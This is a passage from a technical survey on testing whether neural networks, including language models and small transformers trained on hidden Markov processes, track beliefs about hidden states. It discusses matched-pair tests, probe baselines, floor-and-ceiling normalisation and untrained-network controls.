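| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but usually failed the compression test. This test again gives the model many chances to fail, so the score looks worse than the error rate. A model that misjudged 16% of statements at random would also score about 0.21. The low scores show that these models' judgments were unreliable, but not that the judgments depended on the wrong summary of the statements.

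These models are now old. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests recent ones by giving a model the initial state of a small world and a list of events, then scoring whether it reports the complete final state correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event but only 13% of the time after 64. Errors can accumulate quickly under this scoring, since a model with a 97% chance of handling each event correctly would have only a 14% chance of handling all 64 correctly. Every model was also sometimes wrong about the state at one point in a history but right about it at a later point. A model may work out the state afresh for each question, or later events may overwrite the part it had wrong. Matched and same-belief pairs could help separate these errors from reliance on a simple summary.

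### Learning a new task

A model might encode the state but use it only for its original task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with what they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task. Unlike the probes described earlier, it does not read activations. The procedure for a finite set of states is:

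1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model to predict the labels of 100 histories.
3. Record its predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

If the model generalises by state, it should always make the same prediction for two histories with the same state, and often make different predictions for two with different states. The paper scores these two properties separately, with 0 for an uninformative model and 1 for a perfect one. In a task with five positions on a line, a transformer always preferred a legal next move, but scored only 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

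The models were also worse at separating states with the same legal next moves. For the transformer, the second score was 0.63 for these pairs and 0.71 for states with different legal moves. The gap was larger in the board game Othello, where the scores were 0.46 and 0.63. The experimenters used 210 Othello openings that were all reorderings of the same ten moves, so the set of moves in a complete opening did not help identify the board.

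A model can score low and still have information about the state. On Othello, an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, while one already trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. But when both were then trained to judge which player had more discs, the model first trained on moves was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Training on moves had taught the model something useful for a new task that depended on the board, even though its scores had not improved.

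In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits almost perfectly and then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces. The formula that best fitted its force predictions was wrong and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' predictions for the other times were mostly poor, but the test covered only five solar systems.

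### From valid moves to beliefs

Vafa and colleagues describe the need for a deterministic automaton as the main limitation of their 2024 tests. In the running example with states L and R, each next symbol has a probability between 0.27 and 0.73 after every history. With ε = 0.01, every continuation is acceptable after every history, so the tests would treat the process as having only one state. Testing whether a model tracks beliefs requires comparing the probabilities themselves.

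Let P(x | h) be the correct probability of continuation x after history h, and M(x | h) the model's probability. The distance used earlier for beliefs, called the total variation distance, also works for predictions about continuations of length k. The experimenter calculates it between the correct predictions after h and h′, and again between the model's predictions. For a same-belief pair the correct distance is zero at every length, so any distance in the model's predictions is an error. For a matched pair the correct distance depends on the process:

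| Pair | Next symbol | Next two | Next three |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aaaabbba* and *abbbaaaa*, running example | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 10 and 01, zero-one-random process | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

With two hidden states, the difference in the probability of x is the belief gap multiplied by P(x | L) − P(x | R). For the running pair, the gap of 0.476 therefore limits the distance at every length.

A model could have the right distance for the wrong reason, so the experimenter should also check that M(x | h) − M(x | h′) follows P(x | h) − P(x | h′) across continuations and pairs. In the running example, the experimenter can convert the next-symbol probability into an implied belief, P(L) = (P(a) − 0.26)/0.48, which helps to test the leaky count from outputs alone. After *aaaab*, the probability of *a* is 0.56 under the exact belief and 0.68 under the leaky count.

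Teoh and colleagues' definition of a k-observable process is useful for choosing a length. In such a process, two histories that give the same probabilities for the next k tokens also give the same probabilities for all later tokens. The running example is 1-observable. The zero-one-random process is 2-observable, because the probability that the next two bits are 01 equals the belief in "about to emit 0", the probability of 11 is half the belief in "about to emit 1", and the probability of 00 is half the belief in "about to emit the random bit".

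Listing every continuation soon becomes impossible, so the experimenter estimates the model's distance by sampling. They draw continuations x from the model after h and average the larger of 0 and 1 − M(x | h′)/M(x | h). This method needs no acceptance threshold, and with 1,000 samples the standard error is at most 0.016.

Small errors at each step can add up to a large distance over a long continuation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, helps locate these errors because its total is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. If the model's predictions after a same-belief pair already differ at the first steps, the difference was probably present at the end of the histories. If they differ only much later, the model may have stopped tracking the hidden state during the continuation, as in the taxi rides.

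When a language model's token probabilities are unavailable, an experimenter can sample its answers to a question many times after each history. Chen and Yu propose this for pairs of histories that differ in which recipient is waiting for which sensor, and for pairs that agree on this but differ in other details. If the correct answer is the same after both histories and the model gives it at least 90% of the time, the two distributions of answers are at most 0.1 apart. If the correct answers differ and the model gives each at least 90% of the time, the distributions are at least 0.8 apart. The method is less informative when the model is often wrong. If the same answer is correct after both histories but the model gives it only 30% of the time, the upper bound is 0.7 even when the distributions are identical, so the bound doesn't show whether the model treats the two histories alike.

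## Reading beliefs from activations, measured against a baseline

A model can hold a good estimate of the hidden state and still produce bad continuations, as the random-walk taxi model did. A probe tests whether the estimate can be read directly from the activations. Its usual score is R², the share of the target quantity's variance that the probe explains on new histories.

A probe can reach a high R² even if the network does not track beliefs. The activations may only record the symbols, in which case the probe computes the belief from them. Simple features of the input may predict the belief, so any network that passes those features along will score well. Or the belief may be present in the activations without affecting anything the model does later. Testing for this last case requires intervening on the activations.

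In the running example, the number of *a*'s explains 88% of the variance in P(L) over all histories of four symbols, weighted by their probability. The number of *a*'s and the last symbol together explain 98%. A probe R² of 0.97 is therefore consistent with a model that keeps only the number of *a*'s and the last symbol.

### Control tasks and conditional probing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. They also trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every distinct word was given a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe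 was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was only slightly more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising words.

The method assumes that the activations contain nothing relevant to random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its own probe scored 74% on a control task, even though other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The assumption is also doubtful for histories, because activations that identify the last few symbols will help a probe predict any labels that depend on those symbols, including random ones.

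Some recent controls keep more of the data's structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies states from a model's written reasoning into another run and uses probes to predict whether this patching will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The equivalent for beliefs is to shuffle the true values among histories with equal declared statistics. A probe that reads only the statistics then does equally well on real and shuffled beliefs. Shuffling across all histories is a weaker control because it also destroys the relation between the belief and the statistics. *PhysSAE* (2026) found a similar problem in networks that solve physics equations. Shuffling a quantity across points in space destroyed its smoothness, so every smooth quantity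 passed the test easily.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measured what activations add to a baseline, such as a word's encoding before the network has processed its context. Subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score can be misleading. A layer that encoded parts of speech only for ambiguous words would score below the baseline, even if it contained exactly the information the baseline lacked. They therefore trained one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the activations, and took the difference between their scores. ELMo's two upper layers added 0.20 and 0.16 bits about parts of speech by simple subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits by the conditional method, so much of the apparent gap between the layers came from information the baseline already had.

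### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Neither method shows how much there was to find. Garg compares a probe's score with two reference points. Let T be the target, I everything the model received and O a restricted part of it that the experimenter declares. Then

floor = 1 − (average of Var(T | O)) / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − (average of Var(T | I)) / Var(T)

where Var(T | O) is the variance that T still has among cases with equal O. The floor is the highest R² that any predictor can reach from O alone, and the ceiling is the highest it can reach from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

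normalised score = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe can score below the floor, since the activations may have lost some of what O contains. We call it a floor because only the part of a score above it is evidence of anything beyond O.

In the running example, take four-symbol histories and let O be the counts. If the target is the belief, the floor is 0.88 and the ceiling is 1, because the history determines the belief. A probe with an R² of 0.90 recovers only 17% of the headroom. If the target is the hidden state itself, the floor is 0.46 and the ceiling is 0.52, because even the exact belief leaves much of the state's variance unexplained. A probe with an R² of 0.50 recovers 70% of the headroom.

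### A falling score with a steady representation

Garg tested the method on simulated meta-analyses, in which a transformer combines the results of 32 studies to estimate one overall effect. Each study reports an estimate and the variance σ² of its sampling error. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that is not given to the model. A study's proper weight is 1/(σ² + τ²), so the model has to infer τ² from the spread of the estimates. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The restricted information O was the sampling variances, and the full information also included the estimates.

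Garg then changed the data so that sampling error accounted for a median of 71% of each study's variance, up from 31%. The largest model's prediction error rose twelvefold, and the raw probe score fell sharply.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Normalised score | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On the original data, the probe recovered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01), or 78% of the headroom. On the shifted data it recovered (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09), or 82%. The raw score fell because the shifted data contained less information about τ², so no network could have scored above 0.47. For a probe of τ² itself, the raw score also fell, from 0.64 to 0.34, while the normalised score barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85.

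With linear predictors throughout, the share of the available headroom recovered by adding the activations to the sampling variances stayed at 95%. The gain from adding them fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. Conditional probing alone would have shown only the smaller gain, which would have looked like damage to the representation.

The model's predictions got worse on the shifted data, even though the normalised score stayed steady. Its error was within about 3% of the error of an estimator that knows τ² on the original data, but about twice the estimator's error on the shifted data. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the model has to infer τ² from less informative data, but the probe cannot show how much.

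Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. The floor rises toward the ceiling if the target stops depending on the hidden variable. In the running example, the share of *a*'s among the first 101 symbols hardly depends on the hidden state once the model has processed 100 of them, so a high probe score for that share is no evidence that the model infers the state. The ceiling falls toward the floor if the evidence stops revealing the hidden variable. This would happen if L and R emitted *a* with nearly equal probability, and a low score for a probe of the hidden state would then be no evidence against the model.

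The headroom has an upper bound in each case. If changing the hidden variable Z by one unit changes the target by at most L(O), the headroom is at most the average of L(O)² × Var(Z | O), divided by Var(T). If no change in Z can move the target by more than M, the headroom is also at most M² times the information (in nats) that the extra evidence gives about Z, divided by 2 × Var(T). The shifted meta-analyses showed both effects, but the loss of evidence was much larger, since the ceiling fell by 0.36 while the floor rose by only 0.08.

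Comparisons between datasets need the same correction. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but the floors also differed, at 0.60 and 0.13. The probe recovered similar shares of the headroom on the two datasets, 57% and 52%.

### Floors for language-model probes

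For ordinary text, the true ceiling is unknown. Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive normalised score, and estimates the floor by training classifiers on short strings of characters and words. The estimated floor may be too low, because a better classifier might score higher on the same strings.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, and the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Garg's text classifiers were right 92% to 98% of the time on the same conversations, and every probe score lay within the floor's margin of error. The floor left so little room for improvement that the normalised scores, which ranged from −0.24 to 0.27, mean little. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with known attributes, so the wording revealed the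 attributes. The scores therefore cannot show whether the model represents its user. A fairer test would need conversations that reveal the attributes less openly.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and then tested them on different kinds of statement. Probes trained on number comparisons were right 97% of the time on Spanish–English translations. Garg's text classifier, given the same training and test statements, was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The wording of number comparisons is useless for judging translations, so the probes must have used other information in the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports that a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than its activation probe.

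Transfer does not always separate the two explanations so well. A text classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another failed on every "smaller than" statement, because the cues reverse. The published probes were right 7% and 55% of the time on this test, depending on model size. Garg does not normalise scores when the floor is this far below chance.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes on Llama-2 models to predict the locations of named places, with mixed results. For places around the world, spelling alone explained 61% of the variance in location, and the probes explained 70% to 77% of the rest. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33% of the total variance, while the probes explained 22% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one. These places' names often contain a borough or a number, so the scores are not evidence that the models have a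 map of the city.

### From headroom to matched pairs

For belief tracking, the target is the belief b(h) and O is the declared statistics s(h). The full history determines the belief, so the ceiling is 1. The headroom is then the average variance of the belief among histories with equal statistics, divided by its variance over all histories. This is a special case of an identity that Garg proves for any target.

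The variance within a group is half the average squared difference between two members drawn independently. Therefore

headroom = average of (b(h) − b(h′))² / (2 × Var(b)),

where the experimenter draws h from the process and then draws h′ from the histories with the same statistics, each in proportion to its probability. Only matched pairs contribute to this average, since in every other case the two beliefs are equal. The headroom is zero exactly when the declared set is sufficient for the histories that can occur. For four-symbol histories matched on counts, the root-mean-square difference is 0.18 and the variance of the belief is 0.130, which gives the headroom of 0.12 found above.

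Another option is to predict the difference b(h) − b(h′) instead of the belief. Any function g of the declared statistics gives g(s(h)) − g(s(h′)) = 0 for every matched pair. If the experimenter puts the two members of each pair in random order, the true differences average zero, so a constant prediction of zero explains none of their variance. The floor for differences is therefore exactly zero and does not have to be estimated. The ceiling is still 1, so the raw score equals the normalised score.

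### The within-pair test

1. Train a probe r on the activations from ordinary histories, leaving out every group of equal statistics that supplies a test pair.
2. For each matched pair, in random order, compute the difference in the probe's readings and the difference in the true beliefs.
3. Fit a line through the origin that predicts the difference in readings from the difference in beliefs. Report its slope and how closely the points follow it.
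4. Repeat the first three steps with untrained networks of the same architecture, and with a probe whose input is the raw symbols.

The within-pair slope is 0 if the probe's readings depend only on the declared statistics and 1 if they match the exact belief. Most working probes will fall in between, because a least-squares probe pulls its predictions toward the average. On data like its training data, a probe's overall slope equals its R². A probe with an R² of 0.8 should therefore have a within-pair slope of about 0.8 if it distinguishes histories equally well within groups and between them. A within-pair slope of 0.2 would mean that most of its R² came from differences between groups.

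The table gives the results for four-symbol histories in the running example. Each row uses the best predictor of its kind, and the pairs are random draws from each group, as in the headroom formula.

| Predictor's input | R² over all histories | Slope, equal counts | Slope, equal counts and last symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts and last symbol | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Each symbol, in a weighted sum | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
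| Exact belief | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same R² over all histories but differ on pairs that share their counts and last symbol. The third row shows why the raw-symbol probe is needed as a control. A weighted sum of the symbols does no inference beyond choosing its weights, yet it tracks the belief almost perfectly within pairs. A slope of 0.97 from a model's activations would therefore refute the hypothesis that they encode only counts, but it would not be evidence that the model does more than record the symbols.

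To separate the belief from a weighted sum, an experimenter can treat the raw-symbol probe's reading as another declared statistic and choose pairs of histories for which that reading is nearly equal. For example, *baaaabb* and *aababab* have nearly equal leaky counts. The model's probe should have a much steeper slope than the raw-symbol probe on the chosen pairs.

A low slope is also ambiguous, because the activations may contain both the count and the belief, in different directions. On ordinary histories the two are so closely related that a probe may rely partly on the count, which is the same for both histories in a pair and so contributes nothing to the difference between them. Conditional probing reduces this problem by giving the probe the declared statistics as additional inputs. The probe is then less likely to rely on the activations for them, and if it is linear, their direct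 contribution cancels within each pair. Another option is to train a probe on the differences within one set of pairs and test it on another. A high score would show that the information is present in the activations, although such a probe has more opportunity to learn the task itself.

### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It recommends comparing a probe's score on the trained network with scores from many networks with random weights. If k of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

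The paper applied this test to BERT, a language model, by comparing it with a hundred random versions. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random ones only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the encodings of individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

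*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared a network trained to design molecules with an untrained copy. A probe for how drug-like a molecule was had an R² of 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one. Training made the network much better at designing molecules, but these probes could not detect what had changed.

The untrained network should be the same size as the trained one. Hennig and colleagues found that beliefs became easier to read from untrained recurrent networks as the number of units grew, because a linear probe on a large random network can draw on many different functions of the recent past. In their tasks, beliefs take longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. The researchers found the same difference in the activity of every trained network but in none of the untrained ones.

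*PhysSAE* compares against networks trained on other equations as well as networks with random weights, and counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of all the comparison networks. For an HMM, the equivalent is a network trained on a process with the same symbols but a different switching probability. If the probe does equally well on that network, it is detecting something that training on many similar processes would produce. Jerpelea made a similar comparison with planted text.

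### Linear and non-linear probes

Nikolaou and colleagues' result on invertible activations makes unrestricted probes useless here. If the activations determine the entire history, a powerful enough probe can recover the symbols and run the update rule itself. Its within-pair slope would be 1 whether it was applied to a trained network, an untrained network or the raw symbols.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for methods that match a network's internal parts to the steps of an algorithm. Under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they found perfect matches for language models with random weights. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but assumes that networks encode information linearly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues similarly treat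 the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how the information is encoded.

That hypothesis can be wrong even in the running example. A network might store the log odds of L instead of its probability. The log odds change about as much between P(L) = 0.92 and 0.96 as between 0.50 and 0.68, so a linear probe for P(L) would make systematic errors on a network that had tracked the belief perfectly. An experimenter can test both scales if the plan specifies them in advance.

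A small non-linear probe is a reasonable compromise when the same probe, with the same training data, also runs on the raw symbols and on untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang found that reducing their probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity.

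The choice also affects normalised scores. When Garg used only linear predictors on the original meta-analyses, the estimated ceiling was 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82, and the normalised score was 0.95 instead of 0.78. The higher score means that a linear probe on the activations did nearly as well as a linear predictor on Garg's summary of the input, not that the activations held 95% of what could be inferred from the input.

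### Choosing the declared statistics

Stricter matching leaves smaller differences to measure. In four-symbol histories, matching on the last symbol as well as the counts reduces the headroom from 0.12 to 0.02 and the root-mean-square belief difference from 0.18 to 0.07. A probe with typical errors of 0.1 might show a clear slope for pairs matched on counts alone but need far more pairs to show one when the last symbol also matches.

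Garg recommends choosing the restricted information before seeing any probe scores. In one of Garg's series of nested baselines, the target was the energy of a molecule's lowest unoccupied orbital. Expanding the restricted information from the molecule's composition to a broad list of physical properties raised the floor from 0.46 to 0.50 and lowered the normalised score from 0.86 to 0.82, so the choice hardly affected the conclusion. The last two columns of the table above form a similar series for matched pairs.

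Exact matches are scarce in ordinary text, so the experimenter has to estimate a floor, preferably from several kinds of baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes with classifiers based on strings of characters, strings of words and 14 surface statistics such as text length, and with a probe on the average encoding of the tokens before the network processes them. It also keeps all texts from the same source on the same side of each train-test split.

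A classifier can also reveal statistics that the declared set is missing. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model has seen particular benchmark questions before, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. With matched pairs, the experimenter can train a classifier on surface features to pick the history with the higher belief. In the four-symbol histories matched on counts, the classifier would soon learn to use the last symbol, because whenever the last symbols differ, the history that ends in *a* has the higher P(L).

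## Transformers trained on hidden Markov processes

When a known HMM generates a model's training data, an experimenter can compare the exact belief about the hidden state after every history with the model's activations. Shai and colleagues did this with small transformers that had four layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context of ten symbols. They ran each trained network on every possible input, recorded the residual stream at every position, and used linear regression to predict the belief from these recordings.

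### Mess3

Mess3 has three hidden states, each with its own most likely symbol (A, B or C). At each step the process keeps its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 histories produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The regression found a two-dimensional slice of the final layer's activations with nearly the same pattern.

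The pattern emerged gradually as the prediction loss fell. A regression fitted to just 20% of the recordings had a similar error on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the regression placed every history near the centre of the triangle, so it could not produce the fractal from unrelated activations. These controls rule out overfitting, but a simpler summary of the history could still explain the pattern.

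In Mess3, too, the belief about the hidden state and the prediction of the next symbol determine each other, so a test on this process cannot separate them. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × P(state A), and the same formula holds for B and C. The final layer has to encode the prediction anyway, so finding the belief there adds little evidence that the model tracks the hidden state.

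In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) compared belief probes with simple baselines on HMMs with four hidden states and six symbols. The probes explained 78% to 93% of the variance in the belief, but an untrained transformer did about as well, and a baseline using the last four symbols did better. The table gives the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the exact and predicted beliefs, so lower is better.

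| How well symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Poorly | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training may have put little pressure on these networks to learn more. It stopped once the loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the optimum, which a memory of the last two symbols would already achieve in the running example. Shai and colleagues trained for far longer. Still, the table shows that a high R² on an HMM is weak evidence without these baselines.

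A probe can also find the belief in a direction that the network hardly uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the original Mess3 network. They shifted its activations just enough for the probe to read a different belief, then compared the network's output with the prediction that this belief implies. When they fitted the probe with ordinary regression, the output barely moved, and the mean squared error was 0.214. With ridge regression, which penalises large weights, the error was 0.002, although the probe read the belief less accurately.

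The difference arises because ordinary regression divides each direction's covariance with the belief by the variance of the activations along that direction, so a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight. The ridge result shows that the network uses a direction that carries the belief, but in Mess3 that direction could equally well carry the next prediction.

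### Random-random-XOR

The second main process in the 2024 paper can separate the two. Random-random-XOR emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point has to work out where the groups of three begin. The process has five hidden states:

- about to emit the first random bit
- about to emit the second, after a 0
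- about to emit the second, after a 1
- about to emit an XOR of 0
- about to emit an XOR of 1

An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about these states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. In the first three states, even an observer who knows the state exactly gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

Any two bits in the sequence are statistically independent, so the structure appears only among three or more bits. Simple summaries that come close to the belief in the running example therefore work poorly here. After ten bits, the best weighted sum of the individual bits explains 9% of the variance in the belief, compared with 98% for four-symbol histories in the running example. A short memory also increases the loss more here. A predictor that uses only the last three bits has an average loss of 0.907 bits per symbol, while one that has located the groups has a loss of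 0.667.

Shai and colleagues could not find the beliefs in the final layer or any other single layer, but they did find them after concatenating the activations of all the layers. They then compared the distances between pairs of beliefs recovered by regression with two other sets of distances. The true distances between beliefs gave an R² of 0.95, and the distances between next-bit predictions gave 0.31.

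The failure in the final layer is consistent with Teoh and colleagues' point that a transformer's final-layer vector need not be a belief state, since later positions can still use attention to get information from the earlier layers.

### The XOR result as a matched test

Comparing beliefs that share a next prediction amounts to a matched test with the next prediction as the declared statistic. Such a test has a lot to detect here, because after ten bits the next prediction leaves 54% of the variance in the belief unexplained, whereas in Mess3 it leaves none.

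Some pairs of histories from this process also match on visible features, such as counts and recent bits, although the test does not require it. The histories 10001 and 00101 have the same length, counts, last two bits and next prediction, and they are equally probable. Under the process's rule, the final 1 in 10001 must start a new group, so the next two bits must differ. The final 1 in 00101 completes a group, so the next two bits are random. The match is imperfect because the final 1 had a probability of one-third in the first history and was certain in the second.

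The comparison of 0.95 with 0.31 also favours the belief because the regression was fitted to the belief, so its output resembles beliefs wherever it succeeds. The regression could also overfit. The joined vector has 256 numbers, and the process can produce only 1,046 histories of up to ten bits, so a regression on 256 random numbers per history would explain about a quarter of the variance. The paper describes the shuffled and cross-validated controls for Mess3 but not for this process. It does report that the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved, which random features would not explain.

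Shai and colleagues state that they did not test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updates. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so their result does not follow from good prediction alone.

### How attention approximates the update

To explain the decaying sums that they found after the attention step in Mess3 networks, Piotrowski and colleagues derived the belief that a layer could form if each symbol had to contribute independently:

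constrained belief = prior + sum over past symbols of (belief given that symbol alone − prior).

In the running example, a symbol n steps back changes P(L) by 0.3 × 0.8ⁿ, upwards for *a* and downwards for *b*. After *aaaabbba*, the formula gives 0.577 instead of the exact 0.473. After *abbbaaaa*, it gives 1.15, which is too large to be a probability. The next part of the layer must therefore transform these sums into valid beliefs.

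The formula predicts that if Mess3 moves to each other state with probability x, a symbol's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. When x is above one-third, this factor is negative, so the influence should alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one attention head (one set of attention weights) should not be able to produce this pattern. In the experiments, networks with one head predicted worse in this range and represented the beliefs incompletely, while networks with a second head produced the alternating pattern. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a probe score, because Piotrowski and colleagues derived the pattern from the process and then found it in the weights.

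Even within Mess3, the account closely matches the activations after attention only when each state emits its own symbol with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.6, and it does not explain how the later bending works. It also cannot explain random-random-XOR. Any earlier bit, taken alone, leaves the probabilities of the five hidden states unchanged, so every term in the sum is zero except the one for the latest bit. A transformer that tracks this process has to combine bits before adding up their contributions.

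### Several hidden variables at once

A model of ordinary data would have to track many hidden variables, and the size of a joint belief about them grows exponentially with their number. *Transformers learn factored representations* combined five small processes, each with three hidden states; three of the processes were versions of Mess3. Each visible token stood for one combination of the five outputs, and nothing in the training data identified the separate processes. A joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only ten in total. After training, eleven dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the activations, and the belief about each process lay mostly in its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others.

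When the processes run independently, keeping a separate belief about each one loses no information. The experimenters then replaced some tokens at random, so that each token was informative about either all five processes or none. An observer cannot tell which tokens are informative, so its beliefs about the processes depend on one another. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training, which reduced their accuracy somewhat, and added more later if the noise was strong.

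The five separate beliefs are then a good choice of declared statistics, because two histories could agree on all five and still imply different joint beliefs. A network at the ten-dimensional stage should treat such a pair as equivalent, and a fully trained one should not. The published results do not show whether the network represents beliefs or next-output probabilities, because the two correspond one-to-one for each process.

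### A different HMM for every sequence

A network trained on one HMM can learn fixed weights for past symbols. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* prevents this by giving every sequence its own five-state HMM and listing the parameters in a header. No single decay rate suits all of these HMMs, so a count of past symbols that decays at a fixed rate would fail.

The main measure was the entropy, or uncertainty, of the predictions. At the training length of 20 observations, the transformer's entropy differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.0125 bits with 30 observations and 0.029 with 50. A network of similar size with neither attention nor recurrence had errors of about 0.4 bits at every length. Renumbering the hidden states in the header barely changed the transformer's error, as one would expect if it used the parameters rather than fixed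 meanings for the state numbers.

The paper interprets the smooth growth of the error as evidence of a step-by-step algorithm that works at any length, but the error grows almost 400-fold, which suggests that the algorithm is at best approximate outside the training range. Entropy is also an incomplete measure, because a 30% chance of *a* has the same entropy as a 70% chance. The paper describes the training target in one place as the next observation and in another as the distribution over hidden states. If the target was the distribution over hidden states, the network produced beliefs because it was trained to.

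Dai and colleagues studied a harder version of the task, in which pretrained language models must infer the HMM from a string of symbols alone. As the string grew longer, the predictions of twelve models generally approached the optimum. In Qwen-3-1.7B, one of the twelve, a linear probe recovered the belief almost perfectly from most layers. For an HMM with slow switching and noisy symbols, the probe could read the belief from the first three layers, but replacing the entire residual stream at those layers did not redirect the prediction. Beliefs were also readable in OLMo-2-1B, and replacing its activations did not redirect the prediction either.

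Among the approximate methods they compared, the output of a linear predictor over the last four symbols, with weights fitted to the earlier part of the string, had the strongest influence. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate inference with a short window rather than updating a belief step by step. This is a version of the statistic-only hypothesis, but their test did not use matched histories. They chose pairs of histories with different most probable states, and such histories usually differ in their recent symbols too. A more decisive pair would have the same last four symbols and nearly the same fitted weights but lead to different beliefs.

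### Evidence and transitions in planted text

In Jerpelea's experiment with natural-looking text, the probe scored 0.49 for the model trained on the ring and 0.41 for the control. This shows that much of a belief score can come from evidence alone.

Both models learned from the same kind of evidence, and the hidden variable switched equally often in both sets of training text. The only difference was that the variable could switch only to a neighbour on the ring in one set, and to any of the other seven values in the control's. The control's score of 0.41 is therefore what a model can reach by accumulating evidence and gradually forgetting it, with no knowledge of the ring. This is 84% of the ring-trained model's score.

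Knowledge of the ring should help most just after a switch. The ring gives each neighbour a probability of 0.025 at every step, while the control's rule gives each of the other values about 0.007. This advantage of 3.5 to 1 amounts to 1.25 nats of evidence, as much as 12 to 25 tokens provide.

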